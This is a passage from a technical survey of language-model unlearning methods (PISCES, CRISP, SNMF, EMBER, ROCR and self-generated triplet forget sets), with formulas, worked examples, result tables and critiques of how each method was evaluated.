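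The researchers next chose the features that belong to the concept. For Greek culture, they picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" from a list of words that are unusually common in the Wikipedia article, and a program added close relatives such as "Athenian". The program then used vocabulary projection to rank the tokens for every SAE feature, and shortlisted features with more than four tokens from this set at the top or bottom of the ranking. A person reviewed the shortlist, usually in under a minute, and, for example, kept a feature whose tokens all meant "Greek" but rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians, Egyptians and Tajikistan. The researchers also dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered accuracy on a validation sample of MMLU.

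Rebuilding a vector from its features always introduces a small error, and rebuilding every vector in the model would add these errors up. PISCES edits only vectors in which a chosen feature is strong. If $\hat m_f$ is the feature's highest activation on any MLP vector in the layer, the edit covers the vectors with

$$m_f^i\ \ge\ \tau\,\hat m_f ,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\hat m_f=3$ and $\tau=0.5$, for example, it covers every vector on which the feature's activation is at least 1.5. In these vectors PISCES replaces the activation with

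$$\bar m_f^i=-\mu\,\hat m_f ,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. The decoder then turns the altered list of activations back into an MLP vector, which replaces the old one permanently.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to unlearn WMDP's biology questions by changing SAE features while the model was running. They found that setting the feature activations to zero was ineffective and that the activations had to be negative.

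An MLP vector's activation $a_i$ can also be negative, in which case a vector associated with Harry Potter tokens makes those tokens less likely. Reversing the concept feature in that vector would then promote the concept. The researchers therefore run the concept's article through the model to find the usual sign of $a_i$, and flip the sign of the edit where necessary. In practice, this means PISCES needs a text about the concept, although it never trains on one.

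### Removing one feature from a small vector

Suppose an MLP vector has only two numbers and two features, one for Harry Potter with direction $\mathbf{w}_H=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and one for school life with direction $\mathbf{w}_S=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Their activations are 3 and 2, so

$$\mathbf{v}=3\,\mathbf{w}_H+2\,\mathbf{w}_S=(3.4,\,1.2).$$

Let the output embedding of "Hogwarts" be $(1,\,1)$ and that of "school" be $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Assume that no other vector activates the Harry Potter feature more strongly, so $\hat m_H=3$. The table shows how much the vector adds to each word's score when the vector's own activation is 1.

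| Edit | Harry Potter activation | Vector | "Hogwarts" | "school" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (3.4, 1.2) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Feature set to zero | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| PISCES with $\mu=4$ | −12 | (−5.6, −10.8) | −16.4 | 2.0 |

Before rescaling, the original vector makes "Hogwarts" about 100 times as likely. With the feature at zero, the vector hardly affects the word, but attention layers and unedited MLP vectors can still promote it. With the feature at −12, the vector divides the probability of "Hogwarts" by more than ten million, which outweighs substantial promotion from those other components. PISCES therefore makes the vector suppress the concept as well as removing the concept from it.

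"School" is unaffected because its embedding is at right angles to the Harry Potter feature. Real SAEs have many more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. If the embedding of "school" overlapped with $\mathbf{w}_H$ by just 0.1, its score would fall from 2.3 to 0.8 at $\mu=4$, and to −13 at $\mu=50$, the highest strength Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried.

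### Results on eleven concepts

The researchers tested PISCES on Harry Potter, five concepts from the ConceptVectors benchmark and five sensitive concepts, including guns and uranium. For each concept, OpenAI's o3 model wrote simple questions with one correct answer, and 50 of them served as the test. The edited models gave free-form answers, which Gemini 2.0 Flash marked. For every method, model and concept, the researchers tried 100 settings and kept the one with the best balance of forgetting, preserved knowledge and coherence on separate validation questions.

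The table shows accuracy on the target concept after erasure, as a percentage of accuracy before erasure, with 95% confidence intervals. AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, edits lists of single facts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-it |
|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 ± 4.3 | 7.7 ± 2.8 |
| ELM | 15.0 ± 4.4 | 21.2 ± 4.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 8.3 ± 2.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 ± 5.5 | 73.6 ± 6.3 |

PISCES comes first on both models, but its lead over the best competitor is less than a point on each, well within the margin of error. On Gemma, even MEMIT's 16.1% is statistically indistinguishable from PISCES's score. PISCES does seem more dependable, since ELM does well only on Gemma and RMU mainly on Llama. The researchers call its gains in forgetting modest and put more weight on its higher similar-domain accuracy and its resistance to relearning.

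The competing methods may have performed below their best. ELM had only one Wikipedia article per concept to train on, and it used an exponent $\eta$ of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, well above the 500 that Gandikota and colleagues had chosen. PISCES also benefited from human judgement, because a person chose the tokens and checked the features for each concept. However, the comparison tried 100 settings per method, a more thorough search than most in this field.

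PISCES also takes little compute if trained SAEs are already available. By the researchers' estimate, erasing one concept from Gemma takes about $5\times10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, a fifth of what ELM or RMU needs. Erasing further concepts takes almost no extra compute, because PISCES ranks the tokens for each feature only once.

### When the features miss the concept

Results differ widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. To explain these differences, Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated the features they had used in Gemma for alignment and coherence. Alignment is 1 if a feature represents the target concept itself and 0 if it represents something else, such as a broader subject. Coherence runs from 0 to 2 and measures how clearly the feature's tokens express a single idea. The table shows the average ratings for each concept's features.

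| Concept | Features | Alignment | Coherence | Target accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.7 |
| Golf | 9 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.8 |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 4.5 |
| Gun | 17 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| Gambling | 8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| Republic of Ireland | 6 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 10.7 |
| Baseball | 13 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 13.6 |
| Cannabis | 13 | 0.85 | 1.53 | 20.5 |
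| Culture of Greece | 8 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 27.2 |
| Uranium | 7 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 36.8 |
| Pornography | 5 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 40.0 |

For uranium, one of the seven features has "Uranium", "nuclear", "radioactive", "nucleus" and "isotope" among its top tokens. The feature is clear, but it covers nuclear topics in general. A strong edit would presumably have damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects, so the search for the best overall balance may have selected a weak one.

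Across the eleven concepts, the correlation between alignment and remaining accuracy is −0.72, but uranium and pornography account for nearly all of it. The other nine concepts give a weak correlation in the opposite direction, about 0.26. Erasure worked best on Ancient Rome, even though two of its four features missed the concept, while Greek culture had eight well-aligned features and kept more than a quarter of its accuracy. The alignment ratings therefore explain the two worst failures, but they don't predict how well PISCES will do once it has at least some suitable features. Concepts with many features also tended to lose more MMLU accuracy, and guns, with 17, lost the most.

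Why would an SAE lack a feature for uranium? Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, suggest a reason in the way SAEs learn. If the model's internal vectors are sums of uncorrelated components, one for each concept $j$, the reconstruction part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared length of the component (its "energy") and $C_j$ the share of it that the SAE captures. Training therefore rewards progress on a concept in proportion to its energy, whether or not the concept matters to anybody.

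The researchers measured this imbalance in a Qwen model that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors. They found the three strongest directions in the model's activations on background text, removed them from its activations on the authors to be forgotten, and found the three strongest directions in the remainder. The background directions had 329 times as much energy as these. At that ratio, capturing another 0.3% of the background reduces the loss about as much as capturing everything specific to the target. The ratio is a rough guide, because removing the background directions also removes some of the target, and the formula rests on simplifying assumptions. But the result fits the uranium example, where a feature for everything nuclear reduces an SAE's loss more than a feature for a single element.

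Their own SAE, SCALPEL, has an additional training loss that rewards features for responding to many paraphrases of the same facts about an author but not to retain texts. SCALPEL subtracts these features from the model's activations each time the model runs, so it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Choosing features by when they are active

Unlike PISCES, which selects features by the tokens they promote, CRISP (Ashuach and colleagues) selects them by the texts that activate them, with no human check. It runs a target corpus and a retain corpus through the model and an SAE, then counts the tokens in each corpus on which each feature is active. It selects the features with the largest difference between the two counts, then keeps only those whose total activation on the target corpus is also high relative to their total on the retain corpus.

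CRISP then fine-tunes the model with low-rank adapters instead of editing weights by formula. Its loss has three parts,

$$L_{\text{CRISP}}=\alpha L_{\text{unlearn}}+\beta L_{\text{retain}}+\gamma L_{\text{coherence}} .$$

The first is mainly the average activation of the selected features on target texts, which training reduces. The second keeps the model's internal vectors on retain texts close to their original values. The third does the same in the final layer for 20 harmless explanations of topics near the target, such as how vaccines work. As a result, the model learns to suppress a feature in dangerous contexts and may keep using it in others, whereas a PISCES edit applies wherever the edited vector is active.

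A search by tokens can miss relevant features, such as two of those that CRISP selected in Gemma for biosecurity. An automatic labelling tool described one as about flowers, and its top tokens were fragments of computer code, but it was also active on texts about how viruses replicate. The other, labelled "financial crises", responded to poisonings and terrorist attacks. Vocabulary projection would have rejected the first and probably the second. However, both features mix subjects, and CRISP protects what the model knows about flowers or banking only to the extent that the retain texts draw on it.

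On WMDP's biology questions, CRISP lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 30.9%, 3.6 points below RMU's result and 10.5 below ELM's, while MMLU fell by less than a point. It lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 55.3% to 29.7% with no loss on MMLU. CRISP's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On Harry Potter questions, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 74.2% to 29.5%, compared with 34.2% for RMU, but RMU had a slightly higher MMLU score and produced more fluent text. Each method's results were chosen from 200 settings. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that CRISP depends on good SAEs and that some information may survive in distributed form. Its loss measures only what the SAE can detect, so training could in principle move knowledge into directions the SAE has no feature for.

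SNMF avoids the dependence on a ready-made SAE, since it finds features in the concept's own texts. Suslik and colleagues turned it into an erasure method. They factorize the activations of each MLP layer on 300 sentences about the concept and 300 general ones, and a language model picks out the features that match the concept. Each feature has a direction $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ of length 1, which the method removes from the MLP vectors most involved in it:

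$$\mathbf{v}_j\leftarrow\mathbf{v}_j-\delta\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\hat{\mathbf{f}})\,\hat{\mathbf{f}} .$$

With $\delta=1$, the vector loses exactly its component along $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$. With a larger $\delta$, the component becomes negative, as in PISCES. The method edits the layer's input weights in the same way, which also makes it harder for the concept to activate the vectors. In Gemma, it changes under 3% of the MLP vectors in a layer.

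For uranium, this search found 33 candidate features in Gemma from the tokens that activate them, though a language model made the selection and may have been more lenient than the human raters. Overall, SNMF erased less than CRISP. Across 18 concepts in Llama, SNMF lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 43.8%, while CRISP lowered it to 36.9%. Both methods reduced MMLU accuracy by about the same amount.

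### EMBER and the token embeddings

All these methods leave the token embeddings unchanged, so a token such as "Hogwarts" enters the first layer with its original vector. Suslik and colleagues suspected that this vector already contains some knowledge of the concept and helps a model relearn it. Their method EMBER, from June 2026, edits the embeddings, either alone or together with the MLP layers.

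EMBER starts from the distinct tokens in the same 600 sentences. It arranges their embeddings as the columns of a matrix and factorizes that matrix into 100 features for Gemma or 200 for Llama. For each token $t$, this gives

$$\mathbf{e}_t=\sum_i Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i+\boldsymbol\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $Y_{i,t}$ measures how much of it the token contains, and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the features fail to explain. The factorization is sparse because each feature may keep only the 1% of tokens with the largest coefficients. This forces a feature to represent something that a small group of tokens has in common.

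The mass-ratio test then picks out features that belong to the concept. Let $T_C$ be the set of tokens that occur only in the sentences about the concept, and $T_N$ the set that occur only in the general ones. The ratio for feature $i$ is

$$\rho_i=\frac{\frac{1}{|T_C|}\sum_{t\in T_C}|Y_{i,t}|}{\frac{1}{|T_N|}\sum_{t\in T_N}|Y_{i,t}|} .$$

A feature whose coefficients average 0.06 over the concept's tokens and 0.02 over the neutral ones has a ratio of 3, which passes the threshold of 2. Without being told the target concept, a language model then describes what the feature's tokens have in common. A second prompt checks whether that description fits the concept. The two steps are separate because a model told in advance that the concept is Harry Potter might connect any feature about magic with him. On average, only 1.7 features per concept remain in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama.

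Finally, EMBER subtracts the surviving features, $F_C$, from the embeddings of the tokens in $T_C$ that contain them:

$$\mathbf{e}_t\leftarrow\mathbf{e}_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F_C}Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i .$$

If the vector $(3.4,\,1.2)$ from the earlier example were an embedding, $\delta=1$ would leave $(1.6,\,-1.2)$, the vector without its Harry Potter part. With $\delta=5$, the Harry Potter coefficient would become $3-15=-12$, the same as under PISCES. But EMBER subtracts from the original vector instead of rebuilding it, so unlike PISCES it keeps $\boldsymbol\varepsilon_t$. This can matter, because Zehavi and colleagues found that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions did damage even before they removed any feature.

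Factorization also found better features in the embeddings than SAEs did. A published SAE for Gemma yielded concept features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it found general themes such as magic, while EMBER found a group of names. Suslik and colleagues think SAEs need more varied data than a fixed vocabulary provides.

### The direction of the edit

Any change to the embedding of "Hogwarts" might confuse a model enough to lower its score. To test this, Suslik and colleagues edited the same tokens in two cruder ways. One adds random noise proportional to the size of EMBER's edit to each token, with a strength tuned over the same range as $\delta$. The other replaces each token's embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on the target concepts, where guessing would give 25%.

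| Edit of the embeddings | Gemma-2-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| Noise | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| Mean replacement | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 45.8 |

In Llama, noise lowers accuracy by 7.5 points and EMBER lowers it by 38.6, although both change the same tokens, so the difference must come mostly from the direction of the change. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the concept's features, so even strong noise does little to reverse them. General damage to the model does not explain EMBER's larger effect, since MMLU accuracy was 63.6% after EMBER and 64.6% after noise, compared with 65.0% originally.

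Mean replacement removes everything that distinguishes the embedding of "Hogwarts" from those of other tokens, including all its information about Harry Potter, yet Llama still answers 69.6% of the questions correctly, presumably because it can work out the subject from the rest of the question. If EMBER only removed the concept from these embeddings, it should cause no more forgetting than mean replacement. Its larger effect probably comes from oversubtraction, which makes the token's embedding point away from the concept and so counteracts the clues in the rest of the question. The tuning results support this explanation, since forgetting kept increasing until $\delta$ reached about 50, far beyond the value of 1 that would remove the concept's contribution exactly.

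EMBER still erases concepts only weakly on its own, but it works better when combined with other methods. Adding it to SNMF, CRISP or RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the target concept by a further 8.1 points on average across the two models. The drop was largest for SNMF in Llama, from 43.8% to 29.1%, and smallest for RMU in Llama, where accuracy was already at chance. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it mostly suppresses open-ended answers. They also note that EMBER edits only tokens from English text, so a question in another language may still access the concept through unedited tokens.

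### The missing comparison with text-based objectives

The PISCES and EMBER papers report no gradient ascent or NPO baseline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare PISCES with ELM, RMU, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and Suslik and colleagues compare EMBER with RMU, CRISP, PISCES and SNMF. CRISP's baselines were ELM and RMU. These experiments can rank methods that work on concepts, facts or internal activations, but they provide no direct evidence that editing features makes a model forget more than lowering the probability of texts does.

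NPO with a retain term would be easy to add to the PISCES experiment. It could use the same Wikipedia articles as ELM and RMU, with 100 settings and the same rule for choosing among them. The closest existing evidence comes from Zehavi and colleagues, who tested SCALPEL against gradient difference on TOFU and claim only that their method is competitive. TOFU's invented authors are harder to target with features than golf or Harry Potter, because the authors to be forgotten and those to be kept share the same style, vocabulary and question format.

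## Erasing a named entity by redirection or by self-generated facts

To erase a named person or thing, a developer can work from the name instead of searching the weights for features. ROCR (Rank-One Concept Redirection), from Ye and colleagues, edits the weights so that the name produces another entity's internal vector. The triplet method of Yamashita and colleagues prompts the model for facts about the named entity and uses its answers as a forget set.

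### Why the last token of a name matters

Attention in these models moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Stephen" is the same whether the next word is "King", "Fry" or "Hawking". The model can first represent the novelist at "King", where attention can bring in information from "Stephen". According to the interpretability research that Ye and colleagues build on, attention in the early layers gathers the parts of a name at its last token. MLP layers then add facts about the person to the vector there, and the model uses that vector to answer.

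If ROCR replaces the vector before the model retrieves the facts, the change should affect any question that contains the name, whatever its format. In tests on Llama 3 8B, editing early layers worked best, except for the very earliest, where the model may not yet have combined the name's tokens. The main experiments edit layers 4, 5 and 6.

### The three steps of ROCR

As in MEMIT, $W\mathbf{k}$ is the output of one layer's MLP, where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the activations of its MLP vectors. The developer first runs five sentences containing the name through the model and records the activations at the name's last token. The average of these activations, $\mathbf{k}_f$, keeps what the sentences have in common, which is mainly the name.

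The second step computes the output that would turn the target into another entity, for example Donald Trump. Let $\mathbf{h}_f$ be the model's average internal vector after this layer at the last token of the old name, and $\mathbf{h}_t$ the same for the new name. If the MLP's current output for the old name is $\mathbf{v}_f=W\mathbf{k}_f$, the desired output is

$$\mathbf{v}_r=\mathbf{v}_f+(\mathbf{h}_t-\mathbf{h}_f).$$

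A layer adds its MLP output to the internal vector, so replacing $\mathbf{v}_f$ with $\mathbf{v}_r$ turns $\mathbf{h}_f$ into $\mathbf{h}_t$.

The third step changes $W$ so that $\mathbf{k}_f$ produces $\mathbf{v}_r$ while other inputs produce what they did before. Ye and colleagues collect activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. The null space of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ contains the directions that none of these activations use. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto this space, so that $PK_0=0$. The update is

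$$\Delta=\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{k}_f^{\top}P\,\big(\mathbf{k}_f\mathbf{k}_f^{\top}P+I\big)^{-1},\qquad \mathbf{R}=\mathbf{v}_r-\mathbf{v}_f .$$

$\Delta$ is the matrix that the developer adds to $W$, $\mathbf{R}$ is the desired change in the output, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Some algebra reduces the formula to

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathbf{R}\,(P\mathbf{k}_f)^{\top}}{1+\lVert P\mathbf{k}_f\rVert^2}.$$

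This is rank-one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For an input with activations $\mathbf{k}$, the edit changes the output by $\mathbf{R}$ times the number $(P\mathbf{k}_f)\cdot\mathbf{k}\,/\,(1+\lVert P\mathbf{k}_f\rVert^2)$.

Suppose a layer has only two MLP vectors, the Wikipedia texts activate only the first, and the name gives $\mathbf{k}_f=(2,3)$. Then $P\mathbf{k}_f=(0,3)$, whose squared length is 9, and the name's output moves nine tenths of the way to its new value. An input with activations $(5,0)$ is unaffected, but one with $(5,1)$ shifts by $0.3\,\mathbf{R}$, so any input that shares part of the name's unusual activation moves some way towards Trump. The tennis player Billie Jean King may be affected, because her name ends in the same token. The projection protects her only as far as the Wikipedia sample covers the activations that her name produces.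 Since 100,000 texts probably leave few directions completely unused, a working version may have to treat nearly unused directions as empty, which makes the protection approximate.

### Twenty-one seconds, and a new identity

ROCR involves no training. On one A100 GPU, redirecting one person in Llama 3 8B took 21 seconds, while DPO took up to 40 minutes. The developer must also process the Wikipedia sample once per model. The comparison leaves out the work of preparing forget texts, which only the other methods need.

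The choice of new identity somewhat affects how well a model forgets the old one. Ye and colleagues redirected their targets to Trump, Apple's Tim Cook, the novelist Haruki Murakami and Augustin Chaho, an obscure figure about whom a model should know very little. Forgetting was stronger when the new identity was more famous. They suggest that a model knows more about a famous person, and that this knowledge overrides more of what it knew about the target. Redirecting people to the game *Minecraft* or to the avocado worked slightly less well than redirecting them to other people.

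They also tried two destinations that are not entities. Redirecting to random noise, scaled to the length of the original vector, caused slightly less forgetting than standard ROCR. Redirecting to a vector optimised to make the model begin with "Unfortunately I can't" sometimes caused more forgetting, but its success varied more between question formats.

### Whether a false biography counts as erasure

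After the redirection to Trump, Llama answered that Stephen King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal* and that his family settled in Queens when he was 11. King's title "King of Horror" became "King of Real Estates". When the new identity was Tim Cook, the model wrote about a "Stephen Cook" who runs Apple.

These answers hide the true facts from the user, which may be enough for some requests, but they are also false statements about a real person. Someone who asks a company to delete their personal data probably doesn't want its model to identify them as someone else, such as Donald Trump.

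A model that had never read about King would not give these answers either. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term "unlearning" for methods that approximate a model retrained without specified data, and they classify replacing answers as knowledge editing. They also point out that "forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his books, quotations from them or the film adaptations. ROCR gives the developer no obvious way to choose among these, because it redirects the person as a whole.

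*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) sets a standard that ROCR fails. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if the mutual information $I(U(\theta),Y)$ is zero, meaning that nobody could learn anything about the answer from the weights. If King had been born in 1948, training would have produced slightly different weights in Llama. ROCR edits only three matrices, so most of that difference would survive.

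False facts can also fail to hide the true ones. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested WHP+, a successor to Eldan and Russinovich's method that trains a model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. On questions with five options, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 36.7%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. The model also answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question about the targets, true or false. WHP+ adds competing facts by fine-tuning, whereas ROCR changes the vector from which the model retrieves facts, so ROCR won't necessarily leak in the same way. But Sun and colleagues sensibly expect a model that has lost the knowledge to be uncertain or admit that it doesn't know, and that criterion applies to both methods.

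That suggests redirecting the name to a person the model has no information about. Ye and colleagues propose that developers could invent a fictional person for this during pretraining. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) did something similar with existing models in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They compared the SAE features active at the last token of famous names with those active at the last token of invented names from TOFU. For each feature, they subtracted the share of invented names that activate it from the share of famous names that do. They labelled the feature "known" if the difference was above 0.4 and "unknown" if it was below −0.4. Training then lowers the "known" features and raises the "unknown" ones at the last token of the target's name.

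They compared this method with others on 100 people from RWKU, stopping each before accuracy on neighbouring knowledge fell by more than 10%.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: target | Llama 3.1 8B: neighbours | Gemma 2 9B: target | Gemma 2 9B: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Gradient ascent on passages | 69.1 | 82.9 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the last token | 65.5 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 83.2 |
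| RMU on passages | 79.2 | 83.9 | 74.2 | 81.4 |
| RMU on the last token | 56.9 | 83.8 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Towards unknown entities | 46.8 | 83.5 | 57.1 | 82.2 |

The method produces the most forgetting in both models with nearly equal collateral damage, though more than half of the original accuracy remains. In Llama, RMU also improves greatly when it targets the last token of the name instead of whole passages. This supports the idea that much of what the model retrieves about a person passes through that token. But the change makes no such difference in Gemma, so RMU may need different settings for that model.

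### Questions that leave out the name

A user could try to get around ROCR by asking which novelist wrote *The Shining*. The question does not contain the token "King", so the edit has nothing to act on. ROCR changes how the model processes the name when it appears in the context, but does not directly stop the model from answering "Stephen King". After writing the name, the model might continue with facts about Trump, since the name is now in its context. King's pen name, Richard Bachman, would presumably need a separate edit.

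Ye and colleagues report no test that omits the name. The closest is an adversarial prompt that mentions "King's stories" of horror and suspense, then asks where "he" was born. The redirected model wrote about his "tweets and public statements" instead of giving his birthplace. The edit worked with the surname alone in this case, but the surname is the token at which ROCR collects its activations.

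### Letting the model write its own forget set

Yamashita and colleagues do test questions that leave out the name. Their method starts by asking the model for facts about the target "in knowledge triplet format", with examples about Finland, Mary I of England and the film *My Neighbor Totoro*. Whenever the model begins a new line, the program inserts an opening bracket and the target's name, so the model has to complete another fact. Because this can produce false facts, the original model, from before unlearning, checks each triplet, and the method keeps only those it marks as true.

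The original model then rewrites each triplet as ten differently worded sentences. The program splits each sentence after the name, for example into "Harry Potter" and "defeated Voldemort", and applies gradient ascent or NPO only to the second part. This excludes the name and everything before it from the loss, but still includes phrases such as "was born in" when they follow the name. Every triplet begins with the target, so the method never collects triplets in which the target is the object, although the knowledge-graph definition of a concept includes them.

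The model being trained produces a new list of triplets in every epoch, so the loss keeps including facts it can still recall. For Jesus Christ, the early triplets included Bethlehem and the Sermon on the Mount, while the later ones concerned depictions in art and translations of the Bible. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that developers could use this shift towards minor facts to decide when to stop training.

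A second loss covers ordinary prose. Before training, the original model generates several answers to the prompt "Tell me about Harry Potter". Gradient ascent or NPO then lowers the probability of each full answer during training, which alternates between the two losses.

### Results on WIKI-FACT and TOFU

The researchers built WIKI-FACT from Wikipedia articles and Wikidata facts about real people, and had the models unlearn 30 of these people, one at a time. For TOFU, they fine-tuned the models on 20 fictional authors and again removed one at a time. One test masks the target's name in a descriptive text and asks the model to supply it, and the other gives the name and asks for a fact. Both tests use only questions that the original model answered correctly, so the original model scores 100% by definition. The baselines apply plain gradient ascent and NPO to the datasets' own texts, which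 for WIKI-FACT are the Wikipedia articles.

Each cell gives accuracy on names, then on facts.

| Model | Method | WIKI-FACT: target | WIKI-FACT: other people | TOFU: target | TOFU: other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.3 / 12.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 38.9 / 67.9 |
| | NPO | 0.0 / 1.1 | 11.2 / 31.4 | 0.0 / 5.4 | 38.9 / 61.3 |
| | Triplet method, gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.8 / 84.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 72.2 / 69.4 |
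| | Triplet method, NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 84.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 66.7 / 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.6 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 4.1 |
| | NPO | 3.7 / 19.8 | 18.7 / 61.1 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 17.8 / 17.4 |
| | Triplet method, gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 49.3 / 70.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 55.6 / 61.1 |
| | Triplet method, NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 | 50.9 / 76.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 48.9 / 70.2 |

Plain gradient ascent also reaches zero on the target, so the triplet method's advantage is that it damages the rest of the model less. On WIKI-FACT, gradient ascent lowered Mistral's average on seven general benchmarks from 62.2% to 45.0%, while the triplet version with the same loss lowered it to 59.1%. The triplet method still did considerable damage, since Llama could no longer name about half of the other people from their descriptions.

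The researchers checked each model every five epochs, up to 50, and reported the first checkpoint at which both target scores were zero. Because they chose it using the test questions themselves, the zeros don't show that the model would also fail on new questions about the same person. They applied the same rule to every method, but the learning rate rises during training and by epoch 50 is about 15 times its initial value. A method that needs more epochs to reach zero therefore takes much larger steps at the end, which probably exaggerates its collateral damage.

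### What the comparison isolates

The baseline and the triplet method both use gradient ascent as the loss, so the difference in collateral damage must come from how each describes the target. However, the descriptions differ in several ways at once. The triplet method uses the model's own words instead of Wikipedia's, breaks the knowledge into single facts, applies part of the loss only to the words after the name, and updates the facts during training.

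Yamashita and colleagues also trained a version on the self-written descriptions alone, without the triplets. Comparing this version with plain gradient ascent comes closest to isolating the effect of the texts. The table again gives accuracy on names and facts for other people in WIKI-FACT.

| Forget texts for gradient ascent | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 9.3 / 12.4 | 11.6 / 20.6 |
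| The model's own descriptions | 17.0 / 33.1 | 30.2 / 54.8 |
| Own descriptions and triplets | 69.8 / 84.0 | 49.3 / 70.3 |

Self-written descriptions preserve more knowledge about other people on both models, which agrees with what Jin and colleagues found on RWKU. The Llama version still answered 4% of the questions about the target's facts. In Mistral, however, most of the improvement comes from adding the triplets. Running the same triplet procedure with facts from Wikidata instead of the model's own would separate the remaining causes, but that experiment is missing.

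Training on triplets alone has a weakness much like ROCR's. It cut Mistral's accuracy on facts about the target to 23.9%, but given a description of the person, the model still supplied the name 80.1% of the time. Every triplet sentence trains the model to go from the name to a fact, which leaves the reverse direction largely unaffected. Training on descriptions as well addresses this because their loss also lowers the probability of the name. After this training, a model might avoid writing the name while still recognising who is meant, and the test for names wouldn't detect that.

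The triplets captured only 38.0% of the relevant facts that Mistral knew and 42.6% of those that Llama knew, yet both models failed on all the relevant facts. This suggests that forgetting spreads beyond the facts in the triplets, although some of the missing facts may have appeared in the descriptions. Prompting for specific relations, such as place of birth, raised coverage to almost 90% and improved accuracy on facts about other people (from 70.3% to 85.7% in Llama, for example).

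### When self-written texts forget less

Self-generated forget sets do not always work this well. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write 20 question-and-answer pairs about a TOFU author and compared them with the 20 original pairs. With NPO and a retain term, forget quality was 0.53 using the original pairs and 0.09 using the self-written ones. The original pairs also left the model more useful. Replacing some of the self-written pairs with originals generally improved forgetting, so the main problem seems to be that the model's own questions miss too many facts. Yamashita and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for new facts in every epoch.

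MAGE, introduced in *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), searches more widely before training. It asks the model about the target ten times, keeps the people, works and events that recur, and then asks about each of them. It uses the resulting graph to write questions whose answer is the target's name, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. On eight RWKU targets, NPO with these questions lowered Llama 2's score on the target from 0.68 to 0.33, while questions made by Ma and colleagues' simpler method had no effect. But MAGE also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.69 to 0.40.

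Gradient ascent worked about equally well whether the facts in MAGE's questions were all true, all false, or a mix. This may be because MAGE applies the loss only to the answer, which is always the target's name, so even a question based on a false fact trains the model not to produce that name.

On TOFU, the original texts again caused more forgetting than self-written ones. After NPO, the average probability of the right answer was 0.04 with the original texts, 0.07 with MAGE and 0.44 with the simpler questions. Model usefulness, originally 0.63, fell to 0.30, 0.39 and 0.57 respectively. The experiment matched the number of training steps but not the damage to the model, so the original texts may have caused more forgetting only because they changed the model more.

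## Does forgetting carry over to new phrasings and question formats?

A developer who makes a model forget a fact wants it to stay forgotten however a user asks for it. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to test this, and ran ROCR on it alongside gradient ascent, NPO, rejection tuning and DPO. ORT takes part of its data from RWKU and, like RWKU, has 200 famous people as targets. Its questions about each person come in four formats.

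### Two pairs of formats

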